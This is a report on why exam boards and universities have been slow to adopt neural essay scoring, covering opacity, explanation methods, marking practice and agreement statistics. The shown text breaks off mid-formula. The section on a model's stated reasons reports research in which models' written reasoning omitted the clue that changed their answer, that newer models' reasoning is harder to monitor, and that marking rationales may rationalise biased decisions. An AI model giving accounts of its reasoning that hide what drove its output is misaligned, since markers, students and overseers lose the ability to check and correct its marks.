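# Why exam boards and universities have been slow to adopt neural essay scoring: opacity, student trust and human-checked feedback

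## What automated essay scoring is and how far it has been adopted

Automated essay scoring (AES) is the use of software to mark extended writing. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and well-built systems now agree with a human marker about as closely as two human markers agree with each other. Most exam boards and universities still rely on people to award marks. In *Automated Feedback Generation for a Chemistry Database and Abstracting Exercise*, a paper from the University of St Andrews, Morris and Morris (2023) noted that major organisations had not adopted AES, even though it could give students immediate results, spare academic staff hours of marking and cut what governments spend on national exams. They argued that nobody can tell how a neural network reaches its conclusions, which lowers students' confidence in its grades, and that this is probably why the systems "have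 not left the research phase yet".

Automated essay scoring has long been used outside research in several places, so it is only partly true that adoption has been slow. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reported that Pearson's engine was the sole marker of essays in the Pearson Test of English, while the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, for entry to graduate school) and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) combined a machine's score with a human one. Several American states use automated scoring in school tests. Arizona has had some form of computer-assisted scoring since about 2012, according to Fronteras Desk's *Texas is using AI to grade student essays*, and Government Technology reported that in one recent year a machine alone scored about 90 per cent of the essays in New Jersey's state tests and high school exit exams. Texas and New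 Zealand also use automated scoring in public examinations, with human markers checking a share of the work. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reported that New Hampshire had returned its writing tests to human markers after at least five years of machine scoring, though the state called the pause temporary.

England, by contrast, is the clearest case of slow adoption. Its exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole marker, and its *Using AI in marking* (2026) described the technology as "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. Universities are mostly still running pilots and discussing the technology in committees. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reported that British universities were still debating the matter in working groups in October 2026.

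The question is why some testing bodies let a machine award most of their marks while others, with access to much the same technology, will not let it award any on its own.

### Marks, comments and what they are for

Automated feedback is machine-written comment on a student's work, with or without a mark attached. A mistake in a comment usually does less harm than a mistake in a mark, because a student can ignore a poor comment. Morris and Morris expected comments to raise fewer problems of confidence than grades do, so they proposed sending machine feedback first to human markers, who would check it and add to it before the student saw it. They hoped to drop the human step in the long run.

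In judging how far automated scoring has been adopted, the purpose of the assessment matters as much as the product. An assessment is high-stakes if its result affects a qualification, a student's progression or a school's rating. It is formative if it is meant to help the student improve. Singapore's education ministry has started with formative assessment. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a tool the ministry conceived in 2025 to help teachers give detailed feedback on essays. An institution can welcome such a tool and still refuse to let software play any part in final grades, so evidence of "AI in marking" is of little use until one knows which kind of marking it was.

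Systems also differ in whether they give one overall mark or a separate mark for each criterion. In *Automated Essay Scoring*, a survey of the field, Li and Ng used the mark scheme for a GRE essay task as an example. A top essay takes a clear position, develops it with compelling reasons, connects its ideas logically, uses effective vocabulary and makes few grammatical errors. Li and Ng counted six qualities in that description, which an overall mark combines. Some are much easier for software to assess than others. A grammar checker can assess technical correctness fairly well, but judging whether an argument is persuasive may require a deep understanding of what the essay says. Most research has focused on the overall mark, although marks for each criterion would be more useful to students who want to know what to fix.

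Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, noted that the essays in automated essay scoring research are mostly short pieces of around 300 words, which the systems score for quality of writing and not for content. Many of the writers are learning English. A history essay at A level, the main school-leaving qualification in England, is different, so good results on the short essays can't be assumed to apply to it without fresh evidence.

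### From Ellis Page to language models

Researchers usually date the field from a 1966 paper by the American Ellis Page, who scored 276 essays by high school students using 32 measurable features of the text. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that the scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average mark from human readers. This means that the features accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in marks. Page distinguished the true qualities of an essay, or "trins", from measurable stand-ins, or "proxes". He settled for the stand-ins because nobody could describe a marker's judgement precisely enough to program it. For instance, he used the frequency of the words in an essay as a stand-in for the writer's skill in choosing them.

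Page hoped to relieve overworked English teachers, but the most visible users turned out to be testing companies and state education departments, which had far more essays to score. They used what this report calls feature-based engines, which combine measured properties of the text, such as length and error counts, using a formula that experts can read. The measurements could be crude. Li and Ng describe how an early version of e-rater, the engine built by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), judged organisation partly by checking for a five-paragraph pattern with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion.

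Trotter (2002), in *States Testing Computer-Scored Essays*, reported that Pennsylvania had tested computer scoring with about 30,000 students and that Indiana was running a pilot with about 29,000. Catalano (2014), in *The Believability Barrier*, listed West Virginia and Utah as users and Florida as about to join them. Catalano, an industry consultant who had once worked with a maker of essay-scoring software, wrote that the software typically provided a second score alongside a human reader's, and that the essay went to another person if the two scores disagreed.

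In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize. One of its contests, run on the data-science competition website Kaggle, released human-marked essays, up to 3,000 for some questions. Academic researchers have trained and compared their systems on those essays ever since. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026), a guide for American state education agencies, reports that studies from this period already found that a well-developed engine could match the agreement between two human markers. Automated scoring therefore reached "near-human" performance before the neural networks that Morris and Morris were writing about.

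Neural graders, which arrived in 2016, score essays with a neural network that learns its internal weights from data instead of relying on a designer's list of features. In an early design by Taghipour and Ng, one part of the network picked up patterns among neighbouring words and a second part read those patterns in sequence. The network then averaged the second part's outputs and converted the average into a score. Later systems adapted language models that had already been trained on huge quantities of text before being given any marked essays. Lorié and Dadey report that the testing company Cambium has used such models in its scoring since 2020. Cambium sets them up to sort responses into score categories, and they do not generate text.

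From 2023, people could also give a general-purpose chatbot the mark scheme and ask it to mark an essay. Li and Ng tried this in preliminary experiments with ChatGPT and found it considerably worse than systems trained on marked essays, even when they gave it a few marked examples. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do. In February 2026, Lorié and Dadey judged the use of large language models in scoring very successful, but the successes they cite come mainly from models further trained on human-marked responses.

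### How people mark an exam

An automated scoring system has to fit into an existing marking process, which Williamson describes for the main qualifications in England. The process begins with a mark scheme. For a short factual question, the scheme may list the acceptable answers, and the marker only has to look for a match. For an essay, it usually describes several levels of performance. The marker decides which description fits best, then chooses an exact mark within that level's range. Some essay questions carry as many as 40 marks, so two markers can agree on the level and still differ by a few marks.

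Before live marking starts, markers go through training and standardisation, which brings their judgements into line with the mark scheme and with the principal examiner, the senior marker for the paper. The exam board may then monitor their marks statistically as they work. Boards have only a few weeks and limited money, so they do not have every script marked twice. A second marker will probably never see a given essay unless the board picks it for a quality check or someone queries the result. Students have the right to challenge a mark and obtain a review, which Ofqual treats as a basic condition of public trust.

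The human marking that machines are compared with is largely a system of single, unchecked judgements. Often an essay has no one correct mark, only a range of defensible ones, and the principal examiner's view is used as the reference. But a human marker has understood the sentences on the page, and there is a procedure for having another person review the mark.

Automated scoring is also more practical in American state testing than in English exams. In American state testing, expert markers first score a sample of responses, which the testing company uses to train the larger pool of markers. The same sample can train a scoring engine. English boards write new questions for every session and almost never try them out beforehand, so an engine would have no marked answers to learn from on the first day of marking. Most English scripts are also handwritten, so software would have to transcribe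 them before scoring, and any misreading could lead to an error in the mark.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Morris and Morris suggest in a discussion section that opacity is a likely cause of slow adoption, but they don't base this on a survey of students or exam boards. Ofqual's officials also complain that even experts struggle to explain how a neural network arrived at a specific mark. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who worked at ETS, wrote that some high-stakes engines, including e-rater, kept to simple regression formulas for this reason, although more complex models might predict marks better.

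But opacity alone cannot explain the slow adoption. More than a decade ago, experts could interpret feature-based engines, and those engines agreed with human markers almost as closely as markers agreed with each other, yet England's exam boards kept relying on markers. Cambium, meanwhile, added language models to its scoring before ChatGPT existed. In the ETS case, the testing body still used an engine, though opacity influenced which one it chose.

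The simplest rival explanation for slow adoption is that the machines may be less accurate than the headline agreement suggests, at least on the work that universities set. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported a study in which language models could not be relied on to indicate accurately how students had performed. Li and Ng still called essay scoring "largely unsolved" after more than fifty years of research.

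Validity, the degree to which a mark reflects the quality the assessment is meant to measure, is a separate worry. An engine could match human marks very closely by counting features that merely tend to accompany good writing, which is what Page proposed. Williamson stresses that agreement with markers is not enough to establish validity, so a board could accept every published accuracy figure and still reasonably hold back from adopting automated scoring.

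Trust is a separate issue from opacity, because people may distrust a formula they can read and accept an expert they cannot question. Catalano thought in 2014 that the last obstacle was getting buyers to believe that the technology worked, and an academic quoted by The Austin Chronicle called automated scoring in Texas "fundamentally about public trust". Wonkhe notes that students tend to be vehemently opposed when surveys ask about AI marking, but warns that such questions leave out whether a human would be involved. The St Andrews argument also does not explain how students' doubts would delay adoption. Students do not choose how their exams are marked, so their doubts would have to reach the people who decide, through regulators, appeals, politics or the falling value of a qualification.

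Rules may settle whether exam boards can adopt neural essay scoring before opacity or student trust becomes an issue. An English exam board could not use a neural grader as its sole marker even if it trusted the grader completely. Opacity may still be part of the explanation, since a regulator may write such a rule partly because it dislikes systems whose reasoning cannot be inspected. British universities also have a legal reason to keep human markers, because their protection against appeals over academic judgement may depend on an academic having made the judgement.

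Human scoring is a major expense in mass testing. Lorié and Dadey cite $2.5 million, or about $8 a student, for the state samples in reading and mathematics of America's national assessment, and The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas would need fewer than 2,000 temporary markers that year after hiring about 6,000 the year before. Savings on that scale depend on many students answering the same question. The St Andrews exercise produced 207 submissions on 21 different articles over two years, and few university departments could justify building and testing a dedicated engine for so little work. A general-purpose language model that needs only the mark scheme would remove much of the building cost, but somebody would still have to mark a sample of real scripts by hand to check its marks.

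## How a neural grader produces a mark and why the mark is hard to explain

An American school student wrote an essay arguing that students should be able to use mobile phones in school outside lesson time. It received a human mark of 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. In *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, Plasencia-Calaña (2025) used this essay to compare the explanations available from different scorers. How the text becomes a mark depends on the scorer. A feature-based engine measures features of the essay, a trained network turns the essay into numbers that nobody chose, and a prompted language model writes a mark as part of a reply.

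### Features, weights and a sum

In its simplest form, a feature-based engine multiplies each of its measurements by a weight and adds up the results:

mark = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the measurements, the w's are the weights and b is a fixed starting value. The designers fit the weights statistically to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the marks people gave a set of training essays.

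Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine starts at 1.5, adds 0.5 for every hundred words and takes off 0.2 for each error per hundred words. If the phone essay had 400 words and three errors per hundred, it would get 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.6 = 2.9, which rounds to 3. An expert can see that the errors took off 0.6 of a mark, and can object that length should not count at all. Williamson points out that designers have to choose whether to include an irrelevant measurement such as length, since it may bring an engine's marks closer to human ones.

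In practice, feature-based engines are often harder to interpret than this. Companies may refuse to disclose the details of their formulas, and some designs don't use a simple sum. One of Plasencia-Calaña's feature-based scorers combined readability scores with numerical representations of word meaning, using up to 100 rounds of small decision trees. An expert could trace one tree by hand, but would struggle to say what had earned marks across all of them combined.

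### Tokens, vectors and a trained network

A typical neural grader works directly from the essay's text. Software splits the essay into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Plasencia-Calaña used a language model called DeBERTa, which gave each token 768 numbers. The network's encoder then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector based on the others, so that "class" in "outside class" ends up with different numbers from "class" in "social class". The network condenses the results into a single vector, and a final layer converts that vector into a mark.

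The final layer is often just a weighted sum, like the formula in a feature-based engine, but its inputs are the numbers in a vector, which have no names and may have no meaning that a person would recognise. An expert can argue about whether "errors per hundred words" deserves its weight, but can't easily do the same for the 412th number.

Training sets the weights. In a common method, the network scores an essay that people have already marked, and the training program squares the difference between the two marks. If the network gave the phone essay 4.2, the error would be 1.2 and the squared error 1.44. The program then works out, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the error smaller, and shifts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over thousands of essays to bring down the average:

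average error = (1/n) × Σ (machine mark − human mark)²

Because the error is squared, missing by two marks counts four times as much as missing by one. Some designs, including one of Plasencia-Calaña's, treat the possible marks as separate categories and use a different error measure, but they are also trained on human marks.

The network learns from essays and their marks, without the mark scheme, and picks up whatever patterns in the essays predict the marks. If markers were evenly split between 3 and 5 on essays of a certain kind, the network would minimise its squared error by awarding a 4, which none of them gave. Its output is best understood as a forecast of what markers would award. So the literal answer to "Why did I get a 3?" is that markers gave about 3 to training essays that resembled this one in ways the weights encode. A student cannot do much with that answer, and the similarities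 might not match anything in the mark scheme.

A board that owned such a network could list the training essays, print every weight and repeat the calculation exactly, but it still could not easily say which qualities of the essay had affected the mark. Williamson cites testing researchers, Lottridge and colleagues, who say that if a network's marks don't match those of human markers, its developers can do little except change the training settings or add more data.

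Williamson also gives an example specific to England, where Ofqual requires exam boards to consider all the admissible evidence in a student's work. A board can feed the whole essay into a network, but without further tests it could not know whether the mark depended only on the first half.

### A mark scheme in, a mark and reasons out

For the third kind of scorer, Plasencia-Calaña gave the mark scheme and the essay to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI, and instructed it to score the essay as an expert and impartial evaluator. Nobody trained the model on marked essays for the task. Human judgement about marking came from the mark scheme and the wording of the instructions.

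A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. The mark is one of the tokens it picks. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Plasencia-Calaña kept it low to get more consistent marks.

GPT-4o-mini gave the phone essay a 3, the same as its human mark, with four reasons. It described the point of view as vague, the organisation as limited and the vocabulary as simple, and it quoted an ungrammatical phrase to illustrate the errors. This reads much like a marker's comment and is far easier to follow than a vector, but only the point about errors quotes the essay, and the other three would suit many middling essays.

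The board can read the instructions and the mark scheme, but it can't inspect the weights of a commercial model like this one or the text its developer trained it on. The same essay may also get a different mark on a second run. Plasencia-Calaña considers a low temperature enough to keep marks stable, but Williamson cites research in which outputs still varied at a temperature of zero, and notes that companies sometimes update their models without announcing it. If marks can vary between runs, a full explanation of a mark would have to cover chance as well as the essay.

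Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual compares what is known about each type of system, including a fourth type, a language model trained further on marked essays.

| | Feature-based engine | Network trained on marked essays | Language model trained further on marked essays | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts fully follow how it produces a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
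| Do its marks depend on relevant qualities? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Does the same essay always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can the board specify all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The "yes" for feature-based engines at the top of the table is too generous for designs like the one that uses decision trees. The "unknown" entries mean that a network may mark for the right reasons, but its design does not guarantee it, so a board would have to investigate for itself.

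### Understanding a model and explaining one mark

Morris and Morris's complaint about opacity covers two problems, and solving one would not necessarily solve the other. In *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, a Cambridge University Press & Assessment paper, Morley and Walland (2025) separate the two using definitions from an international standard. Interpretability is how well people understand the way the technology works in general, while explainability is how well they understand how it arrived at a given result.

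A regulator deciding whether to approve an engine mostly needs to understand how it marks in general, such as whether it rewards long words even when students misuse them. The student who wrote the phone essay wants to know why that essay got a 3. A general tendency to reward long words would not explain this, because the student's mark may have depended on something else. Equally, the regulator would learn little about the other 100,000 marks from a convincing explanation of one.

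Morley and Walland imagine an examiner who oversees an automated scorer and finds that it has given wrong marks to seed scripts, scripts with known marks that a board mixes in with the others to check accuracy. The examiner can't find out why the marks are wrong, and so can't tell which other scripts have the same problem. This may be the most serious consequence of opacity for an exam board, and it would exist even if no student asked for an explanation.

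### Tracing a mark back to words

Several methods estimate how much each word or measurement contributed to a mark. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of an essay, each with some words missing. It runs them through the scorer and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

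SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from the scorer's average mark and divides the difference between that average and the essay's mark among the features. Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, give an example with five features. The average mark is 3.76 and the essay's mark is 2.46:

3.76 − 0.46 + 0.10 − 0.63 − 0.54 + 0.23 = 2.46

The third feature lowered the mark the most, by 0.63. SHAP's explanations are less exact than a feature-based engine's sum, because features can affect a mark jointly. They look equally exact because the contributions always add up to the mark.

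Suppose a network gives an essay 3.0 without the words "therefore" and "evidence", 3.2 with only "therefore", 3.4 with only "evidence" and 4.0 with both. SHAP averages each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Therefore" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it gets 0.4. "Evidence" adds 0.4 or 0.8, so it gets 0.6. The two shares add up to the full 1.0, but adding "therefore" never changes the mark by 0.4. The network gave extra marks for the combination, perhaps because the two words together often signal a supported argument, and SHAP divides those marks between the words. A student who took the 0.4 literally might add "therefore" throughout the next essay and gain nothing.

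Integrated gradients, a third method, requires access to the network's internals. It starts from a blank input and moves towards the real essay in small steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the mark is to the numbers that represent each word. The total over all the steps gives each word's share of the difference between the blank's mark and the essay's. These shares depend on which blank the analyst chooses, and no blank version of an essay is obviously correct.

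All of these methods can produce a copy of the essay with the influential words highlighted. This can help a developer, who might notice that the student's spelling of a place name is affecting the mark, but it is less useful to the student. If the word "permitting" is highlighted in red, the student can't tell whether it was the wrong word, whether the grammar around it was faulty or whether it often appears in weak essays. Morley and Walland similarly say that LIME and SHAP give a surface-level picture and don't show how the model assessed words and phrases in combination.

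Naming the features doesn't always help either. Plasencia-Calaña found that readability formulas strongly influenced one feature-based scorer on the question about phones in school. These included the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand a text. Telling a 13-year-old that their Fog Index was too low would be accurate but wouldn't help them much.

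### An early attempt to open the box

Kumar and Boulanger made one of the first serious attempts to explain a deep-learning scorer's marks for individual essays. They used 1,567 stories about patience by American seventh-graders, averaging 171 words, from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize. Software took 1,592 measurements of each story, including measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and the links between sentences. Kumar and Boulanger narrowed these to 282, trained networks to predict the mark for style, and used SHAP to explain the predictions.

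The researchers also tested the explanations, which many similar studies do not do. In 500 trials for each essay, they switched off a random quarter of the measurements, then checked whether the predicted mark moved by more than 0.1 and whether the explanation implied that it would. For the shallowest networks, about 64 per cent of the changes predicted from the explanations occurred, and about 42 per cent of the changes that occurred had been predicted. For the deepest networks, the figures were 73 and 52 per cent, rising to 79 and 75 per cent when the researchers counted only changes of more than 0.25.

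SHAP explained deeper networks better than shallower ones, which is surprising because deeper networks are supposed to be more opaque. Even so, the best explanations missed almost half of the smaller changes. The scorers were also fairly weak. They matched the human mark for style exactly on 52 to 55 per cent of essays, while always giving the most common mark would have been right 46 per cent of the time.

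Human markers gave one very short, error-filled essay 1 out of 6 for style, but the network gave it 3. SHAP traced part of the excess to a measure of how many similarly spelled words exist for each word in the text. Kumar and Boulanger suspected that the software had been calculating this for fragments such as "R" and "whe", which are not words. This gave the developers something specific to investigate, but it would have taught the student nothing about writing.

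Their network was much easier to explain than most current neural graders because its inputs were named measurements. SHAP could show, for example, that the word count had raised a mark. When a network takes tokens as input, SHAP can identify words in the essay that affected the mark, but the qualities the network has picked up from those words have no labels.

### Marks for each criterion

A board could explain an overall mark by breaking it into parts. Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Automated Essay Scoring and the Deep Learning Black Box*, did this with the same stories. They predicted separate marks for ideas, organisation, style and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation), then calculated the total from those marks. They measured agreement with markers by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. QWK averaged 0.72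 for the separate criteria and was 0.78 for the total.

Separate marks for each criterion show students what to work on, and they can also reveal errors that can't be seen in a total. Kumar and Boulanger point out that marks of 4, 4, 4 and 4 add up to 16, and so do 3, 5, 2 and 6. A machine could therefore get the total right and still be wrong on every criterion.

But a network also produces each criterion mark, so those marks need explaining too. Their labels may also be misleading. Kumar and Boulanger conceded that their measurements, which concern vocabulary and sentence structure, might not be enough to automate the marking of ideas. A network can still learn to predict the "ideas" mark from these measurements, because students who have good ideas often write good sentences too. The student would then see a mark for ideas that was based on vocabulary and sentence structure.

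### The model's own stated reasons

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave a mark, which seems to remove the difficulty of explaining it. Plasencia-Calaña thinks language models excel at explainability, but acknowledges that researchers have not sufficiently studied whether the explanations are accurate.

GPT-4o-mini wrote "3" first and its reasons afterwards. A language model produces text from left to right, so the written reasons could not have been steps towards the mark. They may still be correct about the essay, but they are weak evidence of how the model arrived at 3.

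Developers can ask for the reasoning before the mark, and many recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This is an improvement because the written steps can influence the mark, but they can also leave out something that influenced it. Morley and Walland describe an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions with and without a clue to the answer. On one set of questions, when the clue had changed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned this only 30 per cent of the time on average.

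The experiment shows that a model can give a fluent account of its reasoning and omit the thing that changed its answer. It does not give a failure rate for comments on essays, because the researchers planted the clues deliberately and the task was not marking. In marking, the equivalent of the clue could be the length of the essay or a turn of phrase typical of one group of students. Williamson quotes a warning from Naismith and colleagues, who studied GPT-4 as a marker, that its rationales could be rationalisations for decisions based on "biasing features".

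Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet still have this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model may give better marks and better-written comments while its stated reasoning reveals less about how it reached them.

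Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar models' reasons for their scores were to those of human markers, to look for the causes of inconsistent scores. Similarity is a good sign that a model's comment would make sense to a teacher, but it doesn't establish that the comment reports what produced the mark, since a model trained on vast amounts of human writing will be good at sounding like a marker anyway.

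A better check is to change the essay. If the model's stated reason for the phone essay's mark is its grammatical errors, a researcher can correct them and score the essay again. If the mark stays at 3, the errors were probably not decisive. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applied a version of this test to the scoring of teaching quality from lesson transcripts. It compared the sentences that language models ranked as important with those that SHAP picked out, and tested both rankings by deleting sentences. The paper noted that, despite the growing use of language models in schools and universities, nobody had systematically compared the models' stated reasons with established methods such as SHAP in this way.

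### Looking inside the network

The most ambitious approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to study the network's internal units and find out what each one does. If it worked well enough, a board could check whether a scorer was responding to the quality of an argument or to the length of the essay, without relying on anything the model had written about itself.

Morley and Walland see promise in this but explain why it is hard. A network often has no single neuron, or unit, for a concept such as photosynthesis. They cite the theory of superposition, which holds that a language contains more concepts than a network has neurons, so the network stores each concept across several neurons. Researchers need a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. This requires access to the network's weights and a lot of computing power, and it gives only a partial picture.

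Part of that account is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in current models are understandable as they are, so researchers can study the network directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

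Other groups have reached similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at breaking a model's computation into a small number of active parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the subjects are unrelated. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

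Shone and Dunlap agree with the older view that facts are spread over many neurons, and that many of these usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. But they argue that researchers can still read the fact, because the neurons involved mostly stand for concepts related to it. Morley and Walland's claim that a concept may have no single neuron of its own is still reasonable, but it now looks like a weaker reason to think that networks are illegible.

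Others have pushed back. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found Goodfire's work convincing in many respects but noted that nobody outside the commercial labs knows whether it applies to those labs' models.

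For exam boards, the number of neurons behind a mark may matter more than whether each one can be interpreted. If a mark depends on thousands of neurons at every token, a complete list of what they do would be longer than the essay and no use to the student. Someone would have to summarise it, and the summary would need checking too. A general audit of a scorer is a nearer prospect than an explanation of each mark. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) has begun this kind of work on essay scoring, probing and steering 25 open models. Probing means looking for information in a network's internal activity, and steering means altering that activity to see whether the output changes. A board would need the model's weights to do this, so it could not audit a closed commercial marking service in this way.

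### How much explanation would be enough

Boards could avoid some of these problems by choosing a scorer that is easier to interpret. Williamson describes designs in which a network estimates qualities that people recognise and a simple formula then turns those estimates into a mark. Anyone could inspect the formula, although the network's estimates would still need investigation.

Williamson cites researchers who call it a myth that choosing a readable engine means accepting less accurate marks. Plasencia-Calaña's results give them modest support. On all 15 essay questions, one of the feature-based scorers agreed with human marks more closely than DeBERTa or GPT-4o-mini did. The support is only modest because GPT-4o-mini is a small model that has long been out of date, and the feature-based scorers were not simple sums themselves.

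Ferrara and Qunbar, whose proposal Williamson discusses, set a less demanding standard. They would accept some opacity if "significant portions" of an engine's features were explainable and relevant and its marks were at least as accurate as human ones. The main attraction of this standard is that a board could meet it, but nobody has agreed how large a portion counts as significant. An engine could have a hundred sensible features and still base its marks mostly on one that made no sense, so the test would have to measure how much influence each feature has rather than just count the features.

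### Are markers black boxes too?

Some philosophers think critics ask too much of machines. Williamson reports an argument from Zerilli and colleagues, who accept that neural networks are opaque but maintain that people are not much less so. Some psychological research supports them, including Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work on how poorly people can account for the processes behind their own decisions. A marker might honestly write "limited organisation" next to a 3 without realising that they gave the 3 because the previous essay had been brilliant.

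Morley and Walland argue that people can trust a marker's explanation to a degree that does not seem possible with current language models, even though they accept that the human mind is in some sense a black box. They reason that a marker can point to places in the script where the student met the criteria or fell short, and can defend the mark to a team leader who queries it. Markers also work within a system of training, standardisation and accountability that reaches up to the regulator. They are often teachers as well, and feel some responsibility to the students.

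Williamson cites two philosophers who reach similar conclusions. Maclure objects to comparing one brain with one network, because societies build institutions such as courts to make up for the weaknesses of individual reasoning. Adams argues that people know the social norms that others have absorbed, which makes human decisions easier to understand even when the person deciding can't explain them.

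In their reply, Morley and Walland defend exam systems well, but they are less successful in defending markers' knowledge of their own minds. They write that a team leader can trust an examiner's explanation if the examiner is being honest, but this doesn't answer the objection that sincere people get their own reasons wrong. Their evidence is also lopsided. They judge language models by an experiment in which a model left out what had changed its answer. For markers, they cite studies in which examiners think aloud, which have much the same weakness as a written chain of thought. They do mention experiments in which researchers varied the apparent sex or ethnic origin of the student and found no bias in the marking. Those experiments are better evidence because they test what markers do rather than what they say, and researchers can run the same kind of test on a machine.

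Many of the institutional safeguards could apply to machine marks too. A board can use seed scripts and statistical monitoring on an engine, and a senior marker can read the phone essay, compare GPT-4o-mini's four reasons with the mark scheme and decide whether 3 is fair without knowing how the model arrived at it. If students are owed a justification that stands up to expert scrutiny, rather than a true account of how the mark was produced, then a neural grader's opacity is less of an obstacle than Morley and Walland suggest. But an expert has to scrutinise each mark, which uses up the time that automation was supposed to save.

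Even if engines and human markers are equally opaque, a board has good reason to want to know more about an engine than about any individual marker. Markers have different quirks, and one marker's hidden bad reason affects only the scripts that marker sees. An engine may mark every script in the country, so a bad reason in its weights would affect all of them in the same direction. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who observes that the public tolerates random error in marking more readily than systematic error.

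## What near-human accuracy means

Morris and Morris wrote that automated systems can grade essays "almost within the level of disagreement between human markers", which is what people usually mean by "near-human" accuracy. Such a claim can be true and still mean little, because some measures of agreement are easy to score well on, and human markers often agree rather poorly with each other.

### Measuring agreement on 204 abstracts

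The difficulty is easy to see in the St Andrews paper, which includes a full table of marks. Second-year chemistry students each summarised a research article in an abstract worth up to 6 marks. Morris and Morris trained a neural grader on public collections of marked school answers and then on 80 per cent of the St Andrews submissions. The table compares the grader's marks for 204 abstracts with the markers'. For example, there were 35 abstracts that markers had given a 3 and the grader gave a 4.

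| Marker's mark | Machine: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 34 | 2 | 1 | 65 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 17 | 68 | 102 | 6 | 1 | 204 |

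Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from machine and marker. Those essays lie on the diagonal of the table, and there are 64 of them, or 31 per cent. Agreement within one mark also counts the 98 near misses, which brings the figure to 162 abstracts, or 79 per cent. Of the other 42, the grader was two marks out on 36 and three marks out on 6. The mean error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction:

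(98 × 1 + 36 × 2 + 6 × 3) / 204 = 0.92 marks

The neural grader was within one mark of the markers' score on 79 per cent of the 204 abstracts. A program that gave every abstract a 3 would have been within one mark on 84 per cent, because the markers gave 171 of them a 2, 3 or 4. It would also have had more exact matches than the neural grader and a smaller mean error.

QWK is designed to expose this kind of empty success. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is:

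QWK = 1 − (Σ w × observed count) / (Σ w × count expected by chance)

w = (machine mark − human mark)² / (number of possible marks − 1)²

The sums run over every cell of the table. Large gaps count for more, as they do in the squared error used in training. The denominator of w is the same in every cell, so it cancels out, leaving an observed total of 98 × 1 + 36 × 4 + 6 × 9 = 296.

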